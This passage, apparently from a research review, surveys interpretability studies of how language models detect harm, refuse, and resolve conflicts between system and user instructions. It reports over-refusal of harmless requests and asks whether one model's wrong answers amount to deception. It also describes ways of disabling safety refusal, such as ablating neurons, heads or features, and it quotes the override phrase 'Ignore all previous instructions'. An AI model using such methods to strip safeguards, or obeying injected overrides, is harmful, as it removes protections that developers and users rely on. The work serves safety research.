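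Other results in the paper make it less certain that the model almost never complied with harmful requests. In 18% of the 520 cases, the new reply was unclear, and some of these replies began the kind of story or article the user had asked for before changing course. A separate test counted 12 of 14 refusals as switching to compliance after the same ablation, but it examined only the first 60 tokens and may have counted warnings as compliance. The safest conclusion is that the 50 neurons control the usual form of refusal, while most of the model's tendency not to help comes from elsewhere.

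Even the form of refusal depends partly on the topic. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, 66% of the top 50 neurons matched those found with general prompts, compared with 94% when they split a general set of prompts in half. The most important neuron for general refusals ranked below 500th for the suicide prompts.

### Three layouts in three model families

The same procedure gave different results in other models. Liu and colleagues describe three layouts: the refusal signal is concentrated in a few late neurons in Qwen, spread through the residual stream in Llama, and shielded from ablation in Gemma. To compare models, they divide the last layer's contribution to the gap by the amount already in the stream entering that layer. A high ratio means the last layer contributes a large share of the gap.

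| Model | Last layer's contribution relative to the incoming stream | Fall in the gap after ablating 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.57 | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.20 | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | not given | 0% |

Across 13 models, this ratio explained 81% of the variation in how well ablation worked. But the results in the table don't match the family labels well. Llama 3.2 3B has a higher ratio and a smaller fall than Qwen3 4B, and Gemma 3 behaves more like Llama than like Gemma 2.

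Some of the differences may come from the search method. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, removing 50 neurons found by a gradient-based method lowered the gap by 49%, against 34% for perturbation probing. Llama's refusal signal therefore looks more spread out when the search misses some of the best neurons. Gemma 2 rescales each layer's feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream. Without a correction for this, the coupling formula picks out irrelevant early neurons, so finding no effect is weak evidence that neurons don't matter in such models.

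The researchers also compared the weights of Qwen2.5 7B before and after its post-training. Every change above their threshold was in the attention weights, and none was in the 50 neurons their method had identified. Post-training seems to have changed the attention heads so that they send a refusal signal through existing neurons. A study that looks only for neurons would find where that signal ends up but miss the attention weights that training changed.

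### Why studies find safety components at different depths

In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how well they detect harm rather than by their effect on refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, then kept neurons that were significantly more active on the harmful ones. To avoid neurons with a general role, they dropped any that responded strongly to ordinary exam questions, and ranked the rest by the AUROC of each neuron's activation.

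The top 2,500 neurons were mostly in the middle and upper layers, with almost none in the early ones. They peaked at layers 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and at layers 15 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. (The count isn't comparable with the 50 neurons in Qwen3 4B. A neuron in these models multiplies two numbers that it computes from the stream, and Tripwire counts each as a separate neuron.)

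To test these neurons, Zhao and colleagues held them at their average activation for harmful prompts while the model wrote its reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 33.1% to 0.3%, but the model also refused 31.3% of ordinary requests. Holding the neurons at these values is therefore enough to cause refusal, but the test doesn't show whether the model can refuse without them, because the researchers didn't switch them off.

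In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) ranked model components separately for detecting harm and for producing a refusal. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" or a "model". "Detection heads" attend more to the dangerous word than to its harmless replacement. "Refusal heads" and "safety neurons" add most to a refusal direction while the model writes its reply. The detection heads were mainly in the early and middle layers, and the refusal heads and safety neurons were in later layers.

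| Study | How it ranks components | Where the top-ranked ones are |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Heads, by attention to the harmful word | Early and middle layers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neurons, by how well they separate harmful from harmless prompts | Middle and upper layers |
| Chu and colleagues | Heads and neurons, by what they add to a refusal direction | Middle and late layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Neurons, by direct effect on the first token | Last fifth of the layers in Qwen3 4B |

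The choice of model explains only some of the differences. Tripwire's neurons peaked later in Qwen than in Llama, but two of the studies had different results even though both examined Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, Tripwire's neurons peaked at layers 12 to 16, while seven of the 15 neurons that perturbation probing ranked highest were in the final layer.

A difference in definition is a better explanation. A neuron that detects harm can do so halfway through the network, whereas one that directly raises the score of "Sorry" is more likely to be near the end. The formulas add to this difference, because perturbation probing counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. In Qwen3 4B, the method also placed the top neurons for arithmetic, factual recall and tool use in the last few layers, and removing those neurons had no effect.

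The ranking for refusal heads and safety neurons may favour late layers too, because it multiplies a component's output by the full length of the refusal direction at that layer, and such directions tend to get longer with depth. Liu and colleagues measured comparable directions for other behaviours in Qwen3 4B and found that their length grew about 700-fold from the first layer to the last.

### Testing the link from detection to refusal

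Chu and colleagues tested whether detection heads feed the refusal heads by swapping only the detection heads' output between paired prompts in six models. Using the "model" prompt's output in the "bomb" prompt closed 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution in five of the models. The reverse swap closed 39% to 71%. The detection heads therefore influenced the refusal heads, but removing their signal had a smaller effect than adding it, which suggests that other parts of the network also pass on information about harm.

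Llama 3 8B was the exception, with effects of only 0.7% and 18%. Removing the top 1% of its detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons still reduced its rate of safe replies under attack from 75% to 2%. The detection heads therefore seem to play a minor role in this model's refusals, and the later components a larger one.

Chu and colleagues also strengthened the components by doubling the output of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads and, in some models, multiplying the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They then attacked the altered models by adding nonsense strings, newly optimised against those models, to harmful requests. Safe replies rose from an average of 43% to about 70%.

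Some of this gain came from the models refusing more readily. In five of the six models, refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous also rose, from 32% to 48% in Mistral 7B, for example. In the sixth, Llama 2, they fell from 69% to 64%. In signal detection terms, strengthening these components lowers the criterion for refusing in most models and may also improve discriminability.

### Learning which parts to remove

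In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave each component an on/off switch and learned the settings by gradient descent, instead of ranking components with a formula. They trained the switches to find a small set of components whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests but preserves its other abilities.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of set:

| Components removed | Harmful requests answered | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
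|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 69.7% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 64.2% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 64.2% |

Neurons look far more important than heads in the last two rows, but for the last row SafeSeek also counted single outputs of the attention weights as neurons, which is unusual. The comparison therefore suggests that small units matter more than whole heads, not that the feed-forward part matters more than attention. Removing a whole head also removes its other functions, which may be why removing the heads-only set reduced general knowledge the most.

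The researchers also looked for a small set of heads and neurons that could maintain safety without the rest of the network. When they kept only 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, the network answered no harmful requests. But a network that has lost about 99% of its components may be unable to answer anything. To show that the set is enough for safety behaviour, a researcher would have to check that the reduced network refuses harmful requests and responds differently to harmless ones.

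The learned sets also don't show that safety behaviour has only one location. Optimisation finds a set that works, much as Arditi and colleagues found a direction that works, but other sets might work equally well. If repeating the search without the first set found another small set that was just as effective, the first would not be necessary.

### Sparse features against a fair baseline

Some researchers prefer features from sparse autoencoders to heads and neurons, because each feature is meant to represent a single concept. If a few features control refusal, removing them should change the model's behaviour with fewer side effects than steering with a whole direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 9B in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They ranked the features at layer 20 by their similarity to a refusal direction, then removed between 50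 and 3,200 of about 16,000.

When both methods changed the activations by the same total amount, removing features produced harmful answers to between 7 and 10 percentage points more of the prompts than steering did. This gap may be due to where the researchers made the changes. They removed features at one layer but steered at every layer, which spread the same total change much more thinly.

Luo and colleagues therefore added two fairer baselines at layer 20. One used the full refusal direction, and the other used only the part of it that the removed features could represent. The table shows the share of prompts that led to an answer that was both harmful and coherent:

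| Size of the change, relative to the activation | Removing features | Full direction | Part within the features' span |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| About 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| About 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

The advantage reversed. The original advantage remained in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but for those models the researchers compared features only with steering at every layer, so the results may have the same flaw.

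Requiring answers to be coherent also matters. After 3,200 features were removed from Gemma 2 9B, only 31% of its replies were coherent. A human reviewer checked a sample of 30 incoherent replies that had been automatically labelled unsafe and judged all of them to be degenerate text. After 1,600 features were removed from the smaller Gemma 2 2B, one automatic judge labelled the replies to 47.7% of prompts harmful, but a judge that checked whether the reply carried out the harmful request labelled only 0.8% harmful. Researchers using only the first judge would have reported that removing the features disabled safety, when it had mostly damaged the model.

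No single feature controlled refusal on its own. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the most effective one led to harmful answers on at most 4% of prompts. Refusal at the layer tested therefore seems to be distributed across features, even though one direction can control it.

### Neurons as units

Single neurons can be hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A neuron's effect can also depend on the sign of its activation. In the two-neuron example, neuron B promotes refusal when its activation is negative and would promote compliance if it were positive, so averaging over both cases could make it look irrelevant to refusal. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found on a larger scale that the neurons that mattered most for safety overlapped heavily with those for helpfulness, but the two behaviours required different activations of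 these neurons.

Behaviours can share neurons without depending on them. In SmolLM3 3B, Liu and colleagues found 26 neurons that ranked highly for more than one of three behaviours (agreeing with the user, using tools and writing code). Removing all 26 affected none of the three. The shared neurons contributed only weakly to each behaviour, and the researchers conclude that the important neurons are each specific to one behaviour.

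## How a detected topic becomes a refusal

Models that recognise a sensitive topic about equally well can respond to it very differently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square. Human reviewers labelled 128 replies that four models wrote in Chinese, sometimes giving a reply more than one label. Frank also trained a probe on all but one of the topics and tested it on the one left out.

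| Model | Most common labels | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Propaganda (94%) | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Propaganda (78%), evasion (41%) | 93.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | Accurate (88%), refusal (12%) | 94.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | Evasion (59%), accurate (34%) | 99.0% |

The probe scores come from only 48 prompts and from the best layer in each model, so the small differences between them mean little. The scores also can't explain why Qwen2.5 wrote propaganda while Phi-4-mini, which had the same score, mostly avoided the question.

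In Frank's explanation, the model detects a topic, a learned process called routing links the topic to a way of responding, and the model writes its output accordingly. Frank infers routing from interventions that change the response but leave detection intact. For example, removing the direction for political sensitivity led three of four models to give accurate answers, so they evidently had the facts, while the fourth invented historical events.

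That experiment doesn't identify the parts of the network that do the routing. In a second paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank looked for them in Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. The paper proposes that an attention head in the middle layers, the gate, passes on a signal about the topic, and that later heads, the amplifiers, strengthen the signal towards refusal.

### Direct contributions and swapped activations

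Frank's search relies on pairs of similar questions, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. The first measure, direct logit attribution, is how much a head itself adds to the model's score for refusing. If x is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, then

direct attribution = x · (average output vector of refusal tokens − output vector of the answer's first token)

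The answer here is the model's ordinary reply to the harmless question. Frank calculates the attribution for both questions and subtracts one from the other. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Like perturbation probing, this measure leaves out effects through later layers, so a head can score close to zero and still matter. Suppose the refusal signal at the end of the network is 100. A gate adds 0.5 directly, and three later heads add 10 each, but 4 of each 10 depend on the gate's output. Direct attribution assigns the gate 0.5% of the signal, but removing the gate would reduce the signal by 0.5 + 3 × 4 = 12.5, or 12.5%.

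Interchange testing can detect such indirect effects. It is a form of patching that swaps one head's activations between the two questions in both directions. The model first writes a short answer to the harmless question. Frank then measures how unlikely the model finds that same answer after each question, as an average negative log-probability per token, ℓ. The difference between the two values is the gap:

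gap = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(harmless)

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's harmless activations)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(harmless, with the head's sensitive activations) − ℓ(harmless)] / gap

For instance, ℓ might be 1.0 after the Berlin Wall question and 3.0 after the Tiananmen question, a gap of 2.0. If swapping one head's activations lowers the 3.0 to 2.9, its necessity is 5%. If the opposite swap raises the 1.0 to 1.04, its sufficiency is 2%. Necessity is therefore a matter of degree here, and a head can have a positive score even if the model hardly depends on it.

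### Three steps to a gate in Qwen3 8B

Frank first calculated the direct attribution of all 1,152 attention heads on 24 pairs of questions. Heads near the end of the network ranked highest. Head 17 in layer 17, which turned out to be the gate, ranked 149th, and it fell to 292nd in a larger test with 120 pairs.

The second step subtracted five times the signal along the political sensitivity direction in individual heads, which reverses the signal rather than removing it. Heads in layers 22 and 23 now dominated the ranking. Head 7 in layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8% of the gap, while the head later identified as the gate came sixth with 1.8%.

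Frank then ran interchange tests on the ten highest-ranked heads from the second step. Head 17 in layer 17 had the best combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%) on the 120 pairs. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. When Frank randomly flipped the signs of the effects 10,000 times, none of the ten heads matched the combined score of head 17 in layer 17. Frank did not run interchange tests on the other 1,142 heads, so a better candidate could be among them.

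The gate's position and attention pattern fit the proposed role. The signal for political sensitivity forms in layers 15 and 16, just before the gate, and the gate attends mainly to the sensitive word. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to depend on information that earlier parts of the model have moved to those tokens.

However, a head that only carries the topic would give the same results. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square, even in a model that censors nothing, because it answers the wrong question. Swapping in a head that carries "Berlin Wall" would make the Berlin Wall answer more likely, and this would count as routing under Frank's measure. The same problem could explain why the effects are so small. If most of the gap comes from the change of subject, even a head that fully controlled refusal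 could account for only a small part of the gap.

Qwen3 8B also refused few of the questions that Frank used to study its refusals. An automatic check counted nine refusals in 120 replies, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. Two human raters marked 22 and 44 replies as refusals, still a minority. Most of the evidence for the gate in Qwen therefore comes from questions that the model answered in some way.

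### Removing the gate

A stronger test of the proposed sequence is to switch off the gate and see whether later heads contribute less to refusal. Frank ran this test on all three models, using 120 pairs per model.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that contributed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
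| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Switching off any head might disturb the ones after it, so Frank compared the gate in Qwen with ten random heads at similar depths. On 20 pairs, removing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for the random heads. The largest reduction from a random head was 7.7%. The gate does seem to be special, but one would expect over a third of its effect from removing an arbitrary head.

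In each model, one later head contributed more without the gate. In Phi-4-mini, this was head 13 in layer 16, which Frank identifies as that model's top amplifier. An amplifier that depended on the gate should have contributed less. This head may be acting as a backup, like the heads Heimersheim and Nanda describe, or the amplifier label may be wrong.

Chu and colleagues used a similar control in six models. Removing their detection heads reduced the contribution of the refusal heads much more than removing random heads did, and removing the safety neurons reduced it further still. The general claim that later components depend on earlier ones is therefore better supported than the claim that one particular head starts the process.

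None of these measurements shows whether the model still refuses. To find out, Frank disabled groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, gave it harmful requests and had human raters label 33 replies per condition without knowing which heads were disabled:

| Heads disabled | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
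| Ten top-ranked heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Phi-4-mini can refuse without its gate. Its refusals depend much more on a group of heads in different layers, some of which can probably make up for the loss of others. Disabling the group of 26 had less effect than disabling the group of ten, possibly because some heads work against refusal and disabling them partly cancels the damage. Frank found both heads that support refusal and heads that work against it.

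The experiment didn't include a group of ten random heads for comparison, though. The raters also judged only whether a reply was a refusal, so some of the 25 replies that weren't refusals may have been incoherent. In Gemma 2 2B, a similar intervention on groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30.

Changing the detection signal had a larger effect on Qwen3 8B than changing the gate. Subtracting enough of the direction for political sensitivity ended all eight refusals about Tiananmen Square. When Frank added the direction to the harmless questions at the highest strengths, the model refused 75% of those paired with questions about Xinjiang and none of those paired with questions about Hong Kong. If refusal depended only on whether the detection signal passed a fixed threshold, the topic should have mattered less.

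Frank also found that encoding a request weakened the signal that reaches the gate.

### Larger models and newer generations

Nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, received the same search but no knockout test. Across all 12, the best candidate's necessity ranged from 1.0% in Mistral 7B to 8.4% in Gemma 2 2B. Four pairs of related models allow a comparison by size:

| Smaller and larger model | Layer of the best candidate | Necessity | Effect of weakening the strongest head |
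|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 13 and 38 | 8.4% and 1.9% | 1.015 and 0.129 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 13 and 38 | 3.4% and 2.6% | 1.422 and 0.083 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 17 and 56 | 1.1% and 3.2% | 0.137 and 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 25 and 79 | 2.4% and 1.3% | 0.906 and 0.016 |

The last column shows how much the intervention lowered ℓ. The drop was smaller in the larger model of every pair, by a factor of 1.3 in Qwen3 and about 57 in Qwen2.5. Larger models may spread routing over more heads, but they also have more heads to begin with, so each one could matter less even if the arrangement stayed the same. Necessity fell in three pairs but rose in Qwen3, which weakens the evidence for a simple trend with size.

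The candidates' positions are a bigger problem. Frank numbers layers from 0, so layer 79 is the last of the 80 layers in Qwen2.5 72B. A head there can't pass a signal to later amplifiers, because there are no later heads. The candidates in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B are also in the final layer, so none of the three heads is a gate in the sense that Frank proposes for Qwen3 8B.

The search can also give different results for the same model. In Llama 3.3 70B, one way of choosing candidates led to a head in layer 77 and another led to a head in layer 26. In Llama 3.2 3B, the best candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of pairs from 16 to 120.

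This instability makes it hard to say whether a circuit moves when a developer releases a new generation. The best candidate is in layer 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and in layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, but the circuit may have moved or the search may have picked out a different part of it. Behaviour did change. In an exploratory test with 24 political prompts, the refusal rate rose from 4% in Qwen2.5 7B to 33% in Qwen3 8B, then fell to 0% in two Qwen3.5 models. Over the same generations, an automatic rating of how strongly replies followed the government's line rose from 2.62 to the maximum of 5, so replies were still censored even when the models no longer refused these prompts. Like the refusal rate, the direct attribution of the top head peaked in Qwen3 8B and fell sharply in Qwen3.5.

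### Political censorship and other refusals

The circuit that handles political censorship may not be the one that handles dangerous requests. In models from three developers, Frank found that the directions for political sensitivity and for harmful requests were almost perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.05, but in a model from a fourth developer the cosine was 0.93 in the early layers. The Phi-4-mini test with harmful requests is therefore more relevant to safety than the detailed search in Qwen3 8B, and its results fit a spread-out group of heads better than a single gate.

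In Qwen3 8B, the feed-forward layers also supplied about 23% of the direct attribution on varied political prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. On one internal measure, swapping or removing the most important feed-forward layers had larger effects than doing so to the gate.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* gives feed-forward layers an even larger role. The researchers used three methods to train the base version of Qwen3 8B to refuse, and feed-forward layers had the strongest effects each time. After preference training, for example, the most influential feed-forward layer had an effect of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the most influential head. But the researchers compared components only in the five layers with the largest overall effects, and those effects peaked late in the network, so they would probably have missed a gate in layer 17.

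Their results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the training method can change which components matter most. The strongest component was an attention head that suppressed refusal when the model was trained by plain imitation, and a feed-forward layer when it was trained with written reasoning.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, used a different method to study two of the models Frank examined. They removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward parts, looking for a small set that would suppress refusal as effectively as removing the direction from the residual stream. Across four models, removing it from 28% to 48% of the parts before the chosen layer was enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect.

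In Phi-4-mini, their set contains nine feed-forward parts and only two attention parts, one of which is in layer 13, where Frank found the gate. This is independent evidence that attention in that layer contributes to refusal, although the layer has 24 heads and the method doesn't distinguish between them. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers stopped just before layer 13, so their set couldn't have included Frank's gate. They could still suppress refusal in this model, which suggests that earlier parts had already assembled the signal that a gate would pass on.

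Siu and colleagues also removed the direction from only the parts outside each set. This had almost no effect on Phi-4-mini and Gemma, but it still suppressed some refusals in Qwen3 4B and in Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. They leave open whether larger models have more such redundancy. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 4B is about as large as Phi-4-mini and had the most redundancy of the four.

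### Refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, follow a similar sequence. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will advertise either product alone. Features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, and these raise the score of "I", the word that usually begins its refusals. Sets of features learned only from pretraining text contain very few about refusal. The model therefore probably learns about many kinds of harm during its main training, and post-training then connects them to refusal. This is close to Frank's distinction between detection and routing.

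Refusals due to missing knowledge work the other way round. When a user asks which sport a person plays, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and the model declines if the person is unknown. A famous name activates other features that suppress these default ones, so the model answers. Recognition prevents a refusal here, so a gate that turns a detected topic into a refusal can't explain every case in which a model declines.

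The diagrams of connected features behind these findings do not show clearly how attention heads choose what to attend to, which Frank studied. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined attention in the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 129 multiple-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose for the answer.

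The model still seemed to encode which answer was right. In about 93% of cases, a feature for correct answers remained more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" interacted with features for harmful content and reduced certain heads' attention to the right option. Steering against this one feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

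Each question had two options, so 48.1% is about what guessing would give. A model that reliably hid the right answer by choosing the wrong one would have scored close to zero. The result fits a disrupted choice better than consistent deception. Goel and colleagues likewise describe the attention scores as muddled.

These preliminary results suggest that refusal can be concentrated in fewer layers than harm detection. Steering a single layer was enough to disable "refuse and redirect". Weakening the harm-detection feature on the right option didn't reliably restore the correct answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but only when the researchers steered more layers and started earlier in the network. This may be because the model builds up its assessment of harm over many layers before a single feature turns it into a refusal.

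## What happens inside a model when instructions conflict

Suppose a user asks a dangerous question and demands a single letter as the answer. If a model that normally refuses the question replies "B", it may not have detected the harm. It may have detected the harm, but the demand for a letter outweighed its tendency to refuse. Or it may have settled on a letter before a refusal could build up. The reply is the same in each case, but the activations should differ:

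| Explanation | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't detect the harm | Weak | Weak |
| Another instruction outweighs refusal | Strong | Builds up, then loses |
| Another task finishes first | Strong | Stops growing once the model has settled on an answer |

Conflicts between harmless instructions are easier to study than conflicts with safety, because a program can check which instruction the reply followed.

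### What the system message adds

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, mostly about format, language and style. One pair asks for a bulleted list and a numbered list, for example, and another for the past tense and the present tense. The researchers tested eight models under four conditions:

- System only: the system message contains one instruction, and the user just sets a task.
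- User only: the user message contains the instruction and the task, with no system message.
- Conflict: the system message contains one instruction and the user message contains the other.
- Same message: the user message contains both instructions.

When given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time, so the instructions weren't too difficult. When instructions conflicted, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of replies, with Llama 3.1 8B the lowest.

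A low score doesn't prove that a model disregards the system message's authority. The system message comes first, so a model that always obeyed the latest instruction would score badly even if it treated both roles alike. The same-message condition measures this habit, and the System Authority Delta subtracts it:

System Authority Delta = (share of conflicts in which the model follows the system message) − (share in which it follows the first instruction when both are in the user message)

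Suppose two models each follow the system message in 30% of conflicts. When both instructions are in the user message, model A follows the first one 10% of the time and model B 50% of the time. A's delta is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, and B's is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Moving the first instruction into the system message made A more likely to follow it and B less likely, even though both models follow the system message at the same rate.

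| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

The result for Gemma 3 is a useful check on the measure. Its chat template has no system role and puts the developer's text in the user's turn, so the delta should be close to zero. In the Gemma 4 family, the delta rises with size, but the larger Llama does hardly better than the smaller one. (The delta uses only the plainest wording of each instruction. When the user's message began "Ignore all previous instructions", both Llamas followed the system message at most 2% of the time.)

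Models did not always follow the developer's instructions, even when they detected a conflict. Gemma 3 27B commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its replies to conflicting instructions, compared with 4.1% for Gemma 4 31B. Llama 3.1 8B used refusal phrases in 6.9% of its replies, although nothing in the instructions was harmful, but it usually did the task anyway.

### Reading the winner from activations

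Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to predict which instruction Llama 3.1 8B would follow, using activations at the last token of the prompt. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each outcome, so guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled labels, balanced accuracy fell to about 0.5.

Some instructions win much more often than others, so a classifier can often predict which instruction wins without seeing any activations. One given only the pair of instructions, the wording of each message and which message contained which instruction scored 0.80. The researchers therefore credit the activations with the remaining 17 points.

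That gap may be overstated. If a model always answers in plain text when one instruction asks for plain text and the other for JSON, a format for structured data, it will follow the system message when the developer asks for plain text and the user when the user does. To predict which instruction it follows, a classifier must consider the pair of instructions and their positions in combination. The metadata classifier weights the pair and the positions separately, so it can't learn this pattern. A classifier that could learn it would be a stricter baseline.

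The probe may also be detecting how the reply will start rather than a judgment about authority. It worked best at layer 26 of 32, at the position where the model computes its first word. By then, the activations may already make an opening bracket for JSON or a dash for a bullet point more likely. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best score (0.951) came from the last token of the finished reply, after the model had followed one instruction or the other. In GPT-OSS 20B, the best score (0.930) came from the first token of the reply.

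The activations seem to contain several signals about particular outcomes, with little sign of a general signal for "the system message wins". A general signal should work across different kinds of instruction, but probes were less accurate when the researchers trained them on one category of conflict and tested them on another. Average accuracy was 0.68 within the same category and 0.50 across categories in Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.65 and 0.56 in GPT-OSS.

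Before Llama writes the first word of its reply, its activations largely determine, or at least reveal, which instruction it will follow. This rules out one explanation of its disobedience, that the outcome is still open when the reply begins and the model drifts towards the user's instruction as it writes.

### Steering towards the system message

To test whether such signals affect the reply, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the opening word. They trained a separate probe for each conflict at layer 12 and averaged the four probe directions. Adding this average raised the share of replies that followed the system message from 0.132 to 0.530. At a lower strength, the share was 0.395 with the average and 0.11 to 0.26 with the individual directions.

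These figures count only coherent replies. With another direction, the program counted 27.6% of replies as following the system message, although 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. The program also misjudged some coherent replies. One steered reply avoided the past tense by using the future, and the program counted it as present tense.

The effect of steering depended on the conflict. For lists and greetings, compliance exceeded 0.65 whichever instruction was in the system message. For the other two conflicts, compliance exceeded 0.65 only when the system message asked for plain text or the present tense, and steering barely worked when the instructions were swapped. The direction may therefore favour the system message in some conflicts and an ordinary style of writing in others.

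The direction that best separated the outcomes came from a mass-mean probe, which takes the difference in means and gives more weight to numbers that vary little within each group. Steering with this direction worked poorly, raising compliance only to 0.156 and causing refusals and repetition.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first number in an activation controls which instruction wins, and the second is a side effect. The two groups differ by (2, 0.2), but the variance within each group is 4 for the first number and 0.01 for the second. The mass-mean probe divides each difference by its variance:

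(2 / 4, 0.2 / 0.01) = (0.5, 20)

The resulting direction points almost entirely along the second number. It works well as a probe because the side effect is small but very consistent. But adding the direction to an activation barely changes the number that controls the outcome. In Llama, the mass-mean direction was almost perpendicular to the ordinary difference in means, with an average cosine of 0.022.

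All these conflicts concern format, wording and style, and the steering experiment used only one model. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to safety behaviour.

### System messages and social authority

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B, compared the system message's authority with social authority. It used 120,000 prompts with conflicting instructions about language, length or keywords. In some prompts, the system message conflicted with the user message. In others, the user message attributed the conflicting instructions to a chief executive and an intern, a scientific journal and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority.

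Probes predicted the outcome of every type of conflict with an AUROC above 0.89. The directions for the three social conflicts were similar, but the direction for system messages was nearly perpendicular to them. Llama therefore seems to represent the outcome of a conflict involving system messages differently from that of a social conflict, such as one between a chief executive and an intern.

Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed to the first word's score through the attention heads. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0%. The instructions pushed the score in opposite directions in 25.6% of the system–user prompts, compared with 16.4% of the majority–minority prompts. Zeng interprets this as the model detecting the conflict between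 roles more strongly but failing to resolve it properly.

If two instructions push a model's output in opposite directions, they are competing, but the model has not necessarily detected the conflict. An instruction to write in French and one to write in English would favour different first words even if no part of the model compared the two instructions.

Zeng then tried to give system messages the influence of social consensus. The steering direction was the average activation for consensus conflicts minus the average for system–user conflicts. In one test, the system message asked for at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than two. With strong steering, the model used it 20 times. When Zeng swapped the instructions, the same steering produced 339 uses, even though the system message now asked for fewer than two. Zeng concludes that the direction strengthens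 instruction following regardless of who gave the instruction. But the steering may only have caused repetition. The evidence is a few examples, many of the steered replies were barely coherent, and random directions sometimes had similar effects.

Zeng's steering direction distinguishes two types of prompt, while the one from Balp-Straffon and colleagues distinguishes prompts where the model followed the system message from prompts where it did not. This makes it less surprising that the second direction could change which instruction the model followed.

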